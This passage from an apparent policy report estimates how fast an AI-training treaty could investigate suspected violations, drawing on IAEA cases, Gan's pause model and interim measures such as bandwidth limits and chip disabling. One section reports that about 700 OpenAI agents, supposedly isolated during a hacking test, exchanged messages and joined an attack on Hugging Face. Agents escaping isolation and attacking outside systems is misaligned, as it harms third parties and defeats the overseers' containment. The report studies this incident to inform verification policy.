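| North Korea | July 1992 | 9 February 1993 (formal) | 1 April 1993 | 1 April 1993 | 9 months |
| Iran, first inquiry | 14 August 2002 | September 2002 | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | 37 months |
| Syria | 24 April 2008 | May 2008 | 9 June 2011 | 9 June 2011 | 37 months |
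| Iran, second inquiry | February 2019 | January 2020 | 12 June 2025 | 28 August 2025, by the E3 | 76 months |

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors wiped surfaces at its Yongbyon plant and sent the samples to laboratories. One isotope in plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium shows when the plutonium was last purified. By July the results pointed to North Korea having separated plutonium several times over a number of years. American satellite images also showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste, and the waste could have revealed how much plutonium the country had made.

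After months of fruitless talks, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the two sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, 51 days after the demand. The Security Council responded on 11 May with a resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider and imposed no sanctions.

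The Board could act so quickly because it had to find only that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. It did not have to establish how much plutonium North Korea had. An AI treaty could likewise make refusal of access a violation, even without proof of a training run. This would put pressure on a guilty state, but also on an honest state that wanted to protect military secrets. A finding of refusal would not establish whether a prohibited model existed.

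**Iran, 2002–2006.** An exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz on 14 August 2002. The IAEA asked to visit in September, and its head first saw the plant on 21 February 2003, 191 days after the revelation. Iran refused to let inspectors take samples at a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, until August 2003. Iran had renovated the building by then, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

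In November 2003 the IAEA reported a long series of undeclared nuclear activities by Iran. Its Board deplored them but did not declare non-compliance until September 2005, 22 months later. The Board referred the case to the Security Council four months after that, and the first UN sanctions followed in December 2006. France, Germany and the UK were negotiating with Iran during most of this period, and Iran had agreed to suspend enrichment for part of it, so governments also benefited from the delay.

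**Syria.** Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor on 6 September 2007. Syria cleared away the ruins and built a new building there. The United States waited 231 days after the bombing to give the IAEA its evidence that the target had been a nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited the site on 23 June 2008, 60 days after the agency received the evidence, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused further visits, including to three other places the agency suspected were connected with the reactor.

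Without further access, the IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Its Board referred Syria to the Security Council by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China opposed action, and the Council took none. Inspectors collected samples at the three other places in 2024, sixteen years after first asking, and found uranium particles at one.

**Iran, 2019–2025.** Israel publicly identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran in September 2018 as a store of nuclear equipment. Iran had emptied it by the time the IAEA took samples there in February 2019, but uranium particles remained. The agency then investigated three more places, and Iran did not let inspectors into two of them until August and September 2020. The IAEA's Board passed five critical resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024, and found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June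 2025. Israel attacked Iran the next day, though its armed forces must have prepared long before the vote.

### What took the time

Laboratory work took up little of the total investigation time. In North Korea, the first discrepancies appeared about two months after inspectors took the first samples. In Syria, the IAEA reported its results 149 days after its visit, or 13 per cent of the 1,141 days between the United States presenting its evidence and the Board making its finding.

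Investigations took much longer when a state refused access. Three years passed between the only early visit to the Syrian site and the Board's finding, and the agency spent most of that time asking for more visits. Syria faced few consequences for refusing, since the Board's response led to no penalty.

Removing evidence slowed the inquiries and weakened their conclusions, as in 2011, when the IAEA went only as far as "very likely." The inquiries could continue because microscopic uranium particles on walls and in soil survive cleaning. A deleted checkpoint may leave no such trace, so investigators of a training run would depend more on captured network traffic.

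The votes took hours, but governments sometimes waited years before holding them. In the first Iranian inquiry, 668 of the 1,137 days (59 per cent) between the revelation and the finding came after the Board had condemned Iran's undeclared work. During that time, governments were deciding whether a formal finding would help or harm the negotiations, rather than waiting for inspectors.

These four cases are some of the hardest the IAEA has handled, so they are a poor guide to how long an ordinary discrepancy takes to resolve. Staff clear up most discrepancies without involving the Board. But a treaty on AI training would need its deadlines mainly for states that resist, and the four cases are more relevant to those states.

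### When the accused cooperates

Two IAEA inquiries took about three months each, even though neither government contested the main facts. Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its secret nuclear weapons programme and invited inspectors in. The IAEA Board found it non-compliant on 10 March 2004, 82 days later. South Korea told the IAEA in August 2004 about undeclared experiments by its scientists, including some with enriched uranium. The Board expressed serious concern on 26 November, 95 days later, and closed the matter without a finding of non-compliance.

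A state can also begin to cooperate during a dispute. Alongside the 2015 deal, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a timetable for settling questions about weapons research, some of them many years old. The Arms Control Association's *Iran-IAEA Framework* says that Iran was to provide information by 15 August, the agency was to send questions by 15 September, Iran was to answer them by 15 October, and the agency was to complete its assessment by 15 December. The IAEA delivered the assessment on 2 December, 141 days after the agreement. Iran had a strong reason to keep to the dates because it could not get sanctions relief until it had supplied the information. The agency still complained that earlier building work at the Parchin military site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

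Only one comparable case involving AI is on record so far. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) belonging to the American developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure.

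The fuller account came on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began and 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents. That day OpenAI published its report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published theirs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test of their hacking skills, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

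No state was accused, and OpenAI cooperated. It held the relevant records, could search them without permission, and let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face, as the victim, also had every reason to raise the alarm, whereas a secret training run has no victim to notice it. The case therefore indicates roughly how long a cooperative investigation takes. In a treaty dispute, the nine days would correspond to the accused state's own answer, which its rivals would not simply accept. The 46 days are closer to what independent experts might need if they received the data immediately.

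### Written limits and actual durations

| Step | Written limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: access after a challenge | 5 days from notice | No challenge ever made; inspectors reached Douma's first site 14 days after the attack under other rules |
| Chemical weapons: final report | 30 days after the inspection | Almost 11 months after the attack on Douma |
| Nuclear tests: on-site inspection | Up to 134 days from the request | Never used; the treaty is not in force |
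| Additional protocol: access to a site in Iran | Normally 24 hours' notice | 7 to 8 months for two sites in 2020 |
| Iran deal: access to a suspected site | 24 days | Never invoked |
| Iran deal: dispute over compliance | 35 days, extendable by consensus | 5 years and 7 months |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | 30 days | 30 days in 2025; the American attempt in 2020 failed |
| IAEA finding against a state that resists | None | 9 to 76 months after the first evidence |
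| IAEA conclusion about a state that cooperates | None | 82 days (Libya), 95 days (South Korea) |
| Hugging Face: responsible agents identified | None | 9 days after the attack began |
| Hugging Face: independent reports | None | 46 days after the attack began |

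## Whether an investigation can finish before the training run

An investigation can stop a prohibited run only if it and the governments' response together take less time than the run still needs. Past agreements suggest how long an investigation might take, and the FLOP formula gives the length of the run. Runs vary far more in length than procedures do, from under three hours to sixteen years for the clusters in the run-time table, so a procedure that is fast enough for one run can be too slow for another.

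### Three worked cases

Suppose a state uses 100,000 H100s for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4. At the table's speed, the run takes 58 days. A hardware alarm on day 10 leaves 48 days. If an inspection takes ten days, the verification body and the governments have 38 days to reach a verdict and act on it. The Iran deal allowed 24 days to settle access to a site and 35 for a dispute over compliance. If those procedures began at the alarm and ran one after the other, they would end on day 69, eleven days after the state had finished its model.

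The next table repeats this subtraction for other procedures. Positive numbers are the days governments would have left to respond, and negative numbers are the days between the end of the run and the end of the procedure. The middle case is the same run at the speed DeepSeek achieved, which lengthens it to 187 days. The last case is a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, discovered one year into a run of 10^26 FLOP.

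| Procedure | Length | 58-day run, 48 days left | 187-day run, 177 days left | Hidden cluster, 804 days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | 9 days | 39 | 168 | 795 |
| Chemical weapons: inspection and final report | 39 days | 9 | 138 | 765 |
| IAEA in North Korea: demand for access to finding | 51 days | −3 | 126 | 753 |
| Iran deal: access and dispute | 59 days | −11 | 118 | 745 |
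| Iran deal: access, dispute and Security Council | 89 days | −41 | 88 | 715 |
| Nuclear tests: longest on-site inspection | 134 days | −86 | 43 | 670 |
| IAEA, first Iranian inquiry: evidence to finding | 1,137 days | −1,089 | −960 | −333 |

If the training run went at DeepSeek's speed, every written procedure would finish in time. Investigators could not count on that, because the accused state can speed up the run after the alarm. If it connected another 100,000 chips on day 10 without losing efficiency, the remaining 48 days would shrink to 24.

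The end of the run may also be the wrong deadline. The cluster passes the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty within the first three hours, and by day 10 it has done about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 86 times that ceiling. The remaining 48 days matter only under a treaty with a much higher ceiling, or to governments that care about the difference between a large model and a very large one. Stopping the run leaves the state with its latest checkpoint, so if governments shut down the cluster on day 40, the state needs only 18 more days on similar chips to finish.

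A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes 28 hours on 10,000 H100s, as does one of 10^25 FLOP on 100,000. MIRI's draft has a faster access rule than any agreement in the table. Once the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, other members may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. If the alarm comes one hour into the run and the Council agrees within another hour, inspectors might enter at hour 26, with two hours left to examine the cluster, reach a verdict and get somebody to act. Re-executing a sample of the operator's records might take only ten minutes, but obtaining the records could take days. No inquiry can be relied on to finish in time, so any protection would have to come from an interim measure such as an automatic pause.

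A hidden cluster of a thousand H100s would take 3.2 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, or about ten years at DeepSeek's speed. If inspectors find the cluster after a year, at least 804 days remain before the run finishes, which is enough for everything in the table except an inquiry as long as the first Iranian one.

Inspectors must find a cluster before they can investigate it, and finding it is the difficult part. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing states from escaping the controls, preventing them from acquiring chips, and detecting hidden capacity. They argue that detection is the first of these to become unworkable as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

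A hidden cluster could be large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. These chips probably went to many buyers, and a buyer may have no connection with a secret state project. But if a government gathered a tenth of the median estimate in one place, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 18 days.

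### A model of the time available to respond

The race between two programmes involves more than one training run. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* how long a country that keeps to a pause has to respond to a rival that secretly resumes development. Gan had in mind an agreement such as Plan A, in which the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

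In the model, a leader and a follower both stop research that makes AI more capable and continue research that makes it safer. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumes on date d of the pause, the leader keeps some of its lead as long as

min{D + ℓ, R(d)} < T_catch(d).

D is the delay until the leader learns of the violation, and ℓ is the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. R(d) is the time left until the pause is due to end, when the leader would restart anyway. T_catch(d) is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen position. It is a breakout time in the wider sense, with the leader's restart as the response that offsets the violation.

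Every finding in the model is public and true, so no alarm is disputed. If a leader waited for a verdict before restarting, the left-hand side would also have to include the investigation time, between D and ℓ. Gan does not make this addition, which is an interpretation of the model.

**Why catching up takes a year.** The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows, and the last stretch depends on the follower's own research. If that research has a constant speed a, the initial gap is G and the monthly share is δ, the follower catches up with a halted leader in

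T = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a).

Gan takes two figures from the AI Futures Project, a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months. In this simplified version, they imply that δG ÷ a is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives a share of 81 per cent, though nobody has measured the share directly.

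A follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause because chip production continues. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. The gap stays the same, but a follower that cheats later can close it faster. Catching up takes 12 months if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheats after one year, and 5.74 months if it cheats after two.

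A detection standard that works at the start of a pause can therefore fail later. If the follower resumes training in month 12 of Gan's pause and the leader finds out ten months later, the follower is already ahead. When states resisted its inquiries, the IAEA took at least nine months to get from the first evidence to a finding. An inquiry that long would fit within the twelve months available at the start of Gan's pause, but not within the 8.61 available a year later, even if evidence appeared on the first day of the violation and the leader could restart immediately.

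### Why a one-in-three chance of detection can deter

The second half of the model asks whether both countries would agree to the pause and keep to it. Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for survival and a further 4 for strategic control of the technology, which the two share equally unless one breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. For each country, the four possible outcomes are then worth

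- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- it breaks out and the rival does not respond: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- it waits while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1.0 each, instead of the 2.5 they would each get if both held back. With monitoring, a country that catches the other advancing early enough can restart its own work and race. Its threat to do so is believable because restarting gives it 1.0, more than the 0.6 it would get by waiting.

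Suppose monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month and the leader has w months in which to respond. The probability of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A state that considers cheating compares 2.5 for certain with a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. If it has a 68 per cent chance of escaping timely detection, the gamble is worth

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5.

A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is therefore just enough to remove the advantage of cheating. The state would gain 0.7 if it succeeded and lose 1.5 if it failed, so it needs to succeed about twice as often as it fails to come out ahead. A state that cheated at this level of monitoring would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. This kind of deterrence makes cheating unattractive on average, but it gives little protection against a government that values control more than the model assumes or underestimates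 the risk of being caught.

Stopping most breakouts would require much more monitoring than deterring them. To hold a breakout's chance of success to 10 per cent over a twelve-month window, monitoring would have to be six times as intense as deterrence requires. At Gan's cost of 27 for each unit of monitoring intensity (m), each country would bear a cost of 5.2 for an agreement that improves its position by 1.5. The most intense monitoring that would be worth its cost to both countries is about 0.056 findings a month, and at that level a secret breakout at the start of the pause would still have a 51 per cent chance of success.

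### The last date at which cooperation holds

Monitoring has to be intense enough to deter and cheap enough for both countries to accept. Gan's two limits are

ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w ≤ m ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ 27,

or 0.383 ÷ w ≤ m ≤ 0.0556. They meet when w is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from the pause. If the leader can restart immediately, w equals the follower's catch-up time.

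| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of cooperating after paying for it | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.638 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.491 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.299 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.044 | barely |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.699 | no |

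In the main example, cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.89 months. If the leader needs one month to restart, this limit falls to month 14.8, and with two months it falls to month 10.9.

If the leader waits for an investigation that begins when monitors raise an alarm, the wait would shorten the window just as a slow restart does. The 59 days of the Iran deal's procedures would end the window at about month 11, even if the leader could restart on the day of the verdict. Adding the 30 days at the Security Council would end it at month 7 or 8. If the investigation and the restart together took longer than 5.1 months, cooperation would not be supportable even on the first day. Halving the cost of monitoring raises that limit to about eight and a half months, which is still less time than the IAEA took to reach its fastest finding against a state that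 resisted.

The model makes waiting look worse than it is because it assumes findings are never wrong. In the earlier example of 100 alarms, only one of the four clusters that failed re-execution had hosted a secret run. A leader that restarted after every failure would end the pause without cause three times out of four, and each mistaken restart would move both countries from 2.5 to 1.0. Gan acknowledges that false findings and private monitoring need a richer model. In such a model, investigating would have a benefit, and some amount of it would be worth its effect on the window.

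The dates also depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. Cooperation would last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, and could not start if it cost twice as much. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. If the agreement also committed both countries to equal, verified safety research, the pause would be worth more to each, and cooperation would last until month 25.5.

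Closer rivals have less time. The follower in the main example relies heavily on diffusion, and its own research equals what it could do with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. A follower with the same six-month lag but as much computing power as the leader, and no diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, cooperation could not start at the baseline cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost. For countries with equal capability, Gan has to define success differently, because any secret progress immediately puts the cheat ahead. If a breakout becomes decisive after twelve months of full-speed progress, the last date for an agreement is month 12.4. If it becomes decisive after six months, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost.

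The threat to restart can also fail. Gan assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario the model is based on implies about 80 per cent. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let its rival advance than join the race, so even perfect inspections would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk would be low enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation could be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

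### Whether one finished run matters

Under the timing test, investigators have lost once the run ends, and in Gan's model they have lost once the follower overtakes the leader. People who study these agreements disagree about how much it matters if a finding comes late.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a deal under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance. Each side would have warning of what the other was doing, and both could continue to develop AI. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that detecting a prohibited run only after the state has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A large run needs many chips, a lot of power and close coordination, so it can produce evidence before the model is finished. He therefore wants chips to attest to their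 use during training, a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious run, and consequences that increase in steps, such as closer inspection or the suspension of access to the other country's market.

The opposite view is that a secret project would fall too far behind to matter. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, report that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The AI Futures Project itself gives the example of a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with some 200 million, about half of them used for AI research. The open projects would have 200 times as much computing power for research. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the secret project would advance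 at about a fourteenth of their speed, not counting anything it learned from them.

This argument works while the open projects are advancing. During a pause, a secret project moving at a fourteenth of full speed would eventually pass them. The same hidden chips are therefore a minor problem if the agreement calls for a managed slowdown, but a serious threat if it calls for a long halt.

A follower that overtakes the leader during a pause may not stay ahead. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the leader's frozen position. Once ahead, it has nothing to learn from the leader, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed. After the scheduled restart, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Gan's game still counts the follower's breakout as a success,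 because a state might be able to use a temporary lead before either country reaches that level.

Scher and colleagues worry for a different reason: they fear that superintelligence would be uncontrollable whoever built it, and they write that a breakout by anyone cannot be allowed to happen even once. On that view, a late verdict is unacceptable even with a lead of many months. However, they set their 10^24 FLOP ceiling below the level at which they expect current methods to produce dangerous models, partly to leave a margin. A finished run just above the ceiling would produce a model comparable to dozens that already exist, so a verdict a week late might do little harm. But the margin shrinks as methods improve, and it gives no protection against a run of 10^26 FLOP.

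A late finding does the most harm if a temporary lead in AI lasts. In that case, the country that is ahead also has little reason to accept monitoring. If leads fade, both countries can tolerate some delay and are more likely to reach an agreement. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings is plausible only if neither government expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. There is little evidence on whether leads last, because no country has yet held a long lead in the kind of AI these agreements are about.

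Daley also doubts that technical experts alone can settle how quickly a system must detect cheating. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the governments, not the seismologists, chose these numbers, based on how much uncertainty each could accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

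He expects the same argument over training runs and describes how it could slow an investigation. A state that fears espionage restricts the data it gives to inspectors. Inspectors are then less certain that it is complying, and politicians who oppose the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of espionage. For a disputed alarm, this would mean more negotiation over each log and visit, so investigation time could grow even as the monitoring equipment improved.

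Daley proposes separating the answer about compliance from everything else the data reveal, letting the inspected state check what the monitors kept, and jointly testing the limits of detection before governments fix their positions. Those tests should measure how quickly a system gives warning. The nuclear equivalent, a group of scientific experts whose work informed the test ban treaty, took two decades. Daley says AI would need much shorter cycles, which companies and scientists could begin without waiting for a treaty.

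### Approval before a run starts

A verification body that examines a run before it begins uses none of the run time. MIRI's draft requires this for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the training facility, and both must approve the run in writing before it starts. Either can refuse or ask for changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body decides in advance which small changes the operator may make during the run.

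Requiring approval before training reverses the effect of delay. When an inquiry follows an alarm, an accused state that is still training gains from each day it delays an answer. A state that needs approval can't start training until it has answered, so it has a reason to answer quickly. The 30-day default in the treaty text on If Anyone Builds It weakens that incentive. MIRI's draft has no such default, which protects against hasty approval but lets either of the two governments delay the other's lawful projects indefinitely.

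Requiring approval also makes alarms easier to investigate, because inspectors only have to determine whether training took place and whether anybody approved it, not how large the operator meant the run to be. A cluster of 1,000 H100s passes 10^22 FLOP in 2.8 hours at the table's speed, so any sustained training there without a signed approval is a violation. Inspectors could determine whether a violation had occurred from traffic patterns and a sample of re-executed records, perhaps long before they could estimate the model's final size.

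Monitors can tell from the approval when a declared run should end. Suppose inspectors approve a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 chips, which should take ten and a half days. If training continues after that, the cluster reaches the 10^24 ceiling 28 hours later, which is too little time for an inquiry. On 100 chips, reaching the ceiling would take almost twelve more days. Since inspectors may require changes before they approve a run, they could insist on a smaller cluster for any run that comes close to the ceiling. The operator would have to wait longer for its model, but this would give the verification body more time to react to an overrun.

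A state that intends to cheat will not ask for approval, so the approval rule does not lengthen the 28 hours that 10,000 hidden chips take to reach the ceiling. The rule helps most where monitors already watch the chips, and it can limit a cheating state to using an undeclared site or making a false declaration.

Chips might eventually be able to block unapproved training runs, which would make the length of an investigation matter much less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys possible controls, including training-time licensing, which would make a run depend on a licence. But it finds that most of the mechanisms suited to treaty verification still need research or are speculative, while those that governments could deploy now are of limited use for a treaty. Any control based on the amount of training computation would also need constant adjustment as methods improve.

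Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that would withstand a capable state that fears being caught, with weaker versions possible within months. They know of little progress since that estimate appeared in 2024. New chips would then have to replace the old ones, or technicians would have to retrofit existing chips, which they think could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Until then, approval would depend on inspectors at the site, and a government could start a run without their signatures.

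## Interim measures for a flagged cluster

If an inquiry would outlast the run, the verification body can still gain time by restricting the flagged cluster while it investigates. The table lists seven measures from mildest to strictest. Its reversal times are unsourced estimates.

| Measure | Effect on the run | How inspectors check it | Lawful work interrupted | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
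| Preserve logs | None | Compare files with saved hashes | None | Immediate |
| Seal a checkpoint | None | Examine the seal and the hash | Minutes, while the system saves | Immediate |
| Add monitors | None | Look for gaps in the readings | Short outages during fitting | Hours |
| Limit bandwidth between chips | Slows large runs | Inspect cables; cameras | Large transfers, perhaps images and video | Hours to days |
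| Stop the disputed job | Stops it on these chips | Power and traffic patterns | That job | Minutes to hours |
| Power off the cluster | Stops it on these chips | Power meters, inspectors | Everything | Hours to days |
| Disable the chips remotely | Stops it on these chips | Signed reports from the chips | Everything | Minutes, if the system works |

### Protecting the evidence

An order to preserve logs suspends routine deletion. The operator computes a hash of each file and sends the hashes to the verification body, which can then detect any later change to a file. Storage costs little, but the order has to come quickly. If the operator keeps records for seven days, an order that arrives three days after the alarm saves only four of the twelve disputed days. Preservation also doesn't correct logs that were already false.

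To seal a checkpoint, the operator saves the current state of the model and inspectors lock the drive in a container with a numbered seal. The checkpoint shows how far the run had got and gives investigators a fixed starting point for re-execution. The container would probably have to stay on site, since the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids inspectors to remove storage devices or data from a training facility. An operator who denies any training will not offer a checkpoint. Inspectors could then ask for a snapshot of the chips' memory, which they would have to take before anyone cut the power, because that would erase the memory. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each chip that could record the memory for comparison with the operator's declarations, but this technology is at an early stage.

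The IAEA has long experience with seals. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. A seal shows whether a container has been opened but does not prevent it. If the seal is intact, inspectors can rely on their last measurement of the contents, and if it is broken, they measure again. They do not have to judge what the state intended, so a government can accept a seal without admitting anything.

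Seals work well for plutonium because it cannot be copied, whereas a sealed checkpoint may be one of several copies. Sealing equipment, such as the circuit breakers of a powered-off cluster or its unused network ports, would be more like sealing plutonium, because a broken seal would show inspectors that someone might have used the chips.

Additional monitoring can start while the cluster keeps working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests temporarily sampling more chips, workloads and employees at the suspect site. Similarly, the IAEA responds to some ambiguous findings by remeasuring a facility's whole stock, which is slow and expensive. The operator bears part of the cost, so it has a reason to keep good records.

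Inspectors could also briefly review the operator's code while recording the chips' power draw. Afterwards they would monitor only the power draw and investigate any departure from the recording. Scher and Thiergart, who propose using the recording as a reference in this way, warn that without one a state could probably disguise training as inference by running it about 20 per cent slower.

New monitors do not slow the run, but they can reveal an attempt to connect more chips or send out a checkpoint. Meters outside the chips use almost none of the cluster's capacity, but monitoring what an AI model does takes more. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that checking its models' reasoning and actions for misbehaviour uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference being monitored. A treaty inspector would be looking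 for something else, but would need a similar share of computing power if software had to read all the cluster's work.

### Limiting bandwidth

Chips that train one model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer queries. Scher and Thiergart use this difference to design a restriction that needs no access to code. The operator divides the cluster into pods of 128 H100s. Links inside a pod keep their full speed, often above 400 gigabits a second, while each pod's connection to everything outside it drops to 1 megabit a second.

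The estimates use Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. In the usual training method, each pod processes different data, and the pods then average their corrections to the weights. At two bytes per weight, each pod must send and receive about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod serving text needs at most about 85 kilobytes a second, 1.5 million times less.

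Newer methods narrow this gap. Pods can average their results about 100 times less often and compress each exchange about 100-fold. If the two reductions multiply, training needs only 13.1 megabytes a second. The proposed limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second is about a hundredth of that and still enough to send text. A third method gives each pod different layers of the model, which reduces the gap between training and inference to a factor of perhaps 1,000. Scher and Thiergart present their limit as an illustration that would need revising as methods change.

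A single pod can still train on its own. At the speed assumed in the run-time table, 128 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 22 hours, 10^23 in nine days and 10^24 in 91 days. In the opening example, the 1,000 chips had 17 days left when the alarm came, and one pod continuing from the latest checkpoint would need about 136. The restriction therefore delays that run by about four months, but it delays an operator who is post-training an existing model up to MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP by only about eight days.

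Inspectors check the limit by examining cables and switches and watching them with cameras. They might also have to enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for training. Text services would continue, but services that handle images or video might not. Loading a model the size of Llama through the restricted link would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection periodically, such as every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to supervise these connections, since an operator could use one to send out a checkpoint.

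Technicians can lift the limit by changing the network equipment back, which suits a temporary measure but also means that a state could lift it after expelling the inspectors. Article VII of the draft treaty, on verifying how chips are used, also lets the technical body limit the chips' speed, memory bandwidth and number format. Running the chips at a tenth of their speed would make the remaining run time ten times longer, but it would slow lawful work just as much.

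### Stopping a job or the whole cluster

Stopping one job leaves the rest of the cluster free for other work. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body pause a declared run that shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause can extend to a whole class of runs and lasts until the technical body considers them safe. A member that has halted a run above the limits needs the technical body's approval to resume it.

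These provisions depend on agreement about which job to stop. The operator in the opening example denies that any training is taking place, so the verification body would have to prohibit a type of work instead. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restricting training, inference and post-training as separate capabilities. An order against training and post-training would not affect an honest operator whose cluster does only inference. A dishonest operator might disguise the training and continue, so inspectors would check compliance from power and traffic patterns and re-execute samples of the declared work. If the order turned out to be unnecessary, a lawful training job could restart from its last checkpoint.

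**Powering off.** Under Article VII of the draft, the operator must power hardware off if the technical body judges that current methods cannot give sufficient assurance against prohibited use. Inspectors or another approved method must then continually verify that it stays off. The clause does not require a finding of guilt or even suspicion, so an innocent meter failure could trigger it. This gives the operator a strong incentive to repair the meter.

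The clause sets no deadline for switching off the cluster and no limit on how long it must stay off, and the United States or China could veto the order. A separate article gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge another member's concern and five days to clarify it. A 28-hour run would be over before either deadline, so the order to power off would have to come before the explanation.

Cutting power to a cluster is easy to verify, since chips without power cannot train, but it also stops every lawful service on the cluster. Scher and Thiergart would reserve it for emergencies and transitional periods, because AI may be earning a lot of money or supporting critical services. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise treats "precautionary pauses" as an emergency measure for extreme cases.

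**Disabling chips remotely.** Article VII also mentions mechanisms that would let the Executive Council disable chips if nobody can verify compliance. One possible design is offline licensing, in which each chip needs a signed licence for a period of time or an amount of computation and stops working if the regulator does not renew it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" for temporarily halting training above a certain size. Its components include offline licensing, caps on FLOP, and groups of chips that can communicate quickly only with one another.

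The length of the licence determines how fast the pause takes effect. With one-week licences, 10,000 chips could do several times 10^24 FLOP before the last licence expired. A licence for 10^19 operations per chip would run out in under three hours, by which time the cluster would have done 10^23 FLOP. But with such short licences, a fault in the licensing system could stop lawful work at every site within hours. Remote control could still work after a state had expelled the inspectors, but it depends on chips that a government cannot tamper with, which are probably years away.

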